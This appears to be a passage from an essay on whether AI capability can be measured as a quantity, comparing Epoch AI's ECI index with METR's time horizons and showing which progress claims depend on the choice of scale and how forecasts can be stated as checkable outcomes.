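Thermometer makers had fixed points that anyone could reproduce, the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI's two reference models, at 130 and 150 points, set the zero and the unit size of ECI in a similar way. But water's freezing and boiling points didn't show which thermometer was right at 50 degrees, and the reference models don't show that 140 is halfway between them. A company can also withdraw a model, and then nobody can test it again. Models with downloadable weights would be more durable fixed points.

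Mercury and alcohol thermometers differed by about six degrees in the middle of the scale, but they ranked warm objects in the same order. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of only 0.73 across 15 AI benchmarks, so AI tests often disagree even about which models rank higher. ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon agree much more closely, but partly because both assume a logistic curve.

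Physicists eventually had a theory that defined temperature independently of the instruments. AI has regular scaling laws, but these predict loss, and universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine. The premise is therefore true for now. Kelvin's definition came more than two centuries after the first thermometers, and people made good use of thermometers in the meantime.

### Whether capability is a quantity at all

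Capability may not be a quantity, though temperature turned out to be one. The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that his field assumed mental traits were quantities without testing the assumption. Length is a quantity because the lengths of two rods laid end to end add up. Military ranks have an order, but the difference between a corporal and a captain is not an amount. Michell considers it an empirical question whether mathematical ability is more like length or rank, and he argues that psychologists built their scales before answering it.

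Abilities can't be laid end to end like lengths, but Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that the order of results alone can provide a test. If ability and difficulty simply add up to determine a result, the results must follow certain patterns. The simplest pattern is that a model that beats another on one set of tasks must not lose to it on a different set. AI models break this rule whenever training improves one skill at the expense of another, as Burnell and colleagues found with reasoning and text prediction. An index maker could include only one kind of task, but would still have to test the remaining patterns.

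Michell also pointed out that item response theory, oddly, derives the sizes of gaps in ability from inconsistency in performance. Suppose two models attempt 100 equally hard tasks, and one solves 50 and the other 73. Under the logistic curve, they are one unit apart. If both became perfectly consistent, solving every task within their ability and none beyond it, each would solve either all 100 or none, so the results could show which model was ahead but not by how much.

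In 2004, Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell that item response models make predictions that data can contradict, so fitting one tests whether the trait is a quantity. That is true of a single model, but curves with different spacings can pass the same test. Michell's objection leaves open whether AI capability is a quantity, though it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that capability has doubled.

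Gregory Lewis considers the more radical response that "AI capability" is nothing more than the various measures and the conversions between them, so it is a mistake to ask which measure shows true capability. Lewis doesn't fully accept this, because the number of notes someone can play per minute would be a bad definition of musicianship, and it could be bad only if "musicianship" already meant something. Lewis adds that people can roughly rank cases and also compare the gaps between them. Most would agree that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, that the United States is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger.

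A moderate version of deflation seems right. The word "capability" is useful for saying that one model is better than another across most tasks, or that one improvement was far larger than another, but it can't support a growth rate to two significant figures.

### The same models on two graphs

The difference is easiest to see when the same models appear on two scales. Epoch AI fits the best ECI scores with two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, while METR's time horizons grow exponentially. The table gives both for six models, along with a horizon calculated from ECI alone by the formula

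horizon = 4 minutes × 2^((ECI − 126)/4)

| Model | Release | ECI | METR's horizon | Horizon calculated from ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 11 min | 8 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 38 min | 72 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 min | 155 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 293 min | 256 min |
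| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 719 min | 609 min |

Under the formula, the horizon doubles every four ECI points, slightly fewer than the five in Epoch AI's early estimate. The formula fits these six models only roughly, but every horizon calculated from it is within a factor of two of METR's. One graph is therefore roughly an order-preserving transformation of the other.

Suppose both graphs are 29 centimetres tall, with GPT-4 at the bottom and Opus 4.6 at the top. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 takes up about five centimetres on the ECI graph and 17 centimetres on the graph of METR's horizons in minutes. On the METR graph, the first three models fall within the bottom centimetre and a half. Lewis notes that, if minutes measured capability directly, this one update would be a bigger advance than everything in AI up to Opus 4.5.

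*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses the same relationship with Anthropic's version of the index. A straight line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon had an R² above 0.99. It predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR later measured about 3.1 hours for an early version of the model, so the prediction was almost twice the measured value despite the close fit.

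The two measures don't fully agree on the order of models either. GPT-5.4 scores slightly above Opus 4.6 on ECI, but its METR time horizon is under six hours, about half that of Opus 4.6. Restretching a scale can't reverse the order of the models on it, so the two measures must either capture somewhat different abilities or contain errors. Error is a plausible explanation because both measures have wide confidence intervals.

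### Claims that survive restretching

The formula can show which claims depend on the choice of scale. The table compares ECI with the minutes calculated from it, so any difference comes only from the change of scale.

| Claim | On ECI | In calculated minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Opus 4.6 is ahead of o3 | yes | yes |
| When a model first passed 145 points, or 108 minutes | April 2025 | April 2025 |
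| How far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed OpenAI | about 4 months | about 4 months |
| When models were halfway from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 | December 2024 | November 2025 |
| Gain from o3 to Opus 4.6, relative to the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3 | about half | about 3 times |
| Opus 4.6 relative to GPT-4 | 1.2 times | about 150 times |

The answers in the first three rows stay the same under any restretching. The lag for Kimi K3 is the time between the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's first model at its level, in March 2026 and the release of Kimi K3 that July. Calculating it requires only matching levels and comparing dates. The lag is still uncertain, because Kimi K3's 90% interval on ECI allows a lag of about three to seven months. Another set of tests could also give a different lag, because it would replace the scale, which is a much bigger change than restretching it.

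The last three rows depend entirely on the scale. The two gains in the fifth row each took about ten months, so the rate of progress either halved or tripled, depending on the scale. The earlier gain includes the arrival of reasoning models, which makes it unusually large on ECI, but whether the later gain was smaller or larger still depends only on the scale. "Twice as capable" also depends on the scale, since the same pair of models can differ by a factor of 1.2 or 150.

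Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated in 2024 also depends on a choice of this kind. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon before looking for acceleration, but did not transform ECI. If the horizon were measured in minutes instead, a steady doubling time would count as acceleration. The choice is sensible because the logarithm of the horizon and ECI both rise in nearly straight lines, but it does not follow from the data.

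A gap in capability is larger than any gap it contains, however anyone stretches the axis. For example, the step from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 is larger than the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on every scale. When neither gap contains the other, which one is larger can depend on the scale.

Claims that a model arrived early also depend on the choice of scale. The arrival date is the same on any scale, but the old trend depends on which scale the forecaster used to draw it as a straight line. Claude Fable 5 reached an ECI of 162.5 in June 2026. On Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning, that level would have come around May 2029, so progress seems to have run three years ahead of the old trend. If the forecaster instead converts the scores to minutes and draws a straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the same model arrives more than 150 years early.

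### Stating a forecast without a unit of capability

A forecaster can name an observable result, a date and a probability. For example, they might give a 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, some AI agent will produce acceptable work on half of the Remote Labor Index's 240 freelance projects. They should also specify who judges the work and how much the agent may spend.

Anyone can score such a forecast afterwards. One common rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an agent passes the mark in time, the forecaster who said 60% scores 0.16 and the one who said 90% scores 0.01. If no agent does, they score 0.36 and 0.81. The forecasters don't have to agree on how much more capable the successful agent is.

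Index trends can help forecasters choose dates. Epoch AI projects that the best models will have an ECI of 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. Extending this projection suggests that they will reach 175 around May 2027, with a rough range of December 2026 to September 2027. But few people know what 175 points means, and Epoch AI may revise the scale. Epoch AI also converts ECI values into expected scores on particular benchmarks, which are easier to check later.

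Getting a date from a trend still requires choosing a scale. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, METR's horizon grew by 598 minutes in about ten months. It would take more than 12 years to reach a working month of 167 hours if it kept gaining minutes at that rate, but about 14 months if it kept doubling as fast as it did over that period.

Forecasters can choose between these by checking which curve has predicted past results better. METR found that an exponential curve fitted horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in minutes. This is a good reason to expect the shorter wait, provided whatever drove the doublings continues. But the better fit doesn't show that minutes, or their logarithms, are the true units of capability.

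Even a claim about speed can be restated this way. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score for the end of 2026, and models passed it months before then. Progress on that test was therefore faster than Todd predicted, regardless of how much ability a percentage point represents.
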